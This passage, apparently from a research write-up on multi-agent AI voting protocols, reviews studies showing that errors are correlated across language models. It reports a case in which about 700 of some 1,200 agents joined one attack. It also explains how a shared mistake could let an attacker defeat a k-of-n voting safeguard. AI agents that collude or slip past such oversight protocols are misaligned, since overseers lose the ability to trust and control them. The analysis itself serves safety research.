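Different models share errors too. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 and 0.58 between the errors of GPT-4o and those of two other models, close to the 0.5 in the table. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of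 questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

More capable models may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that are more accurate, or that share a developer or underlying architecture. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that such correlations leave some risk in a committee of any size and can change the best number of votes to require.

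All these studies measure wrong answers, not mistakes in following a protocol, so they can't provide a value of ρ for the voting protocol. But a shared mistake could defeat the protocol. If every copy overlooked the margin, the group would in effect be voting with λ = 0, and a single attacker could make k − 1 willing agents act alone every time.

An attack that works on one copy may also work on the others. In one case of large-scale joint misbehaviour, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That is more than half the group, and no solution to the imperfect problem can tolerate that many when the task needs at least two agents.

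Using different models reduces shared errors somewhat. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, four different Claude models misjudged a teammate together in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the Opus model, even though the mixed group's members were less accurate individually. But mixed groups have their own difficulties. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how well they reach consensus, and that most of the open-source ones reached it less often than humans. Agents that reach consensus can still be wrong. In simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups based on four of eight models confidently adopted false claims.
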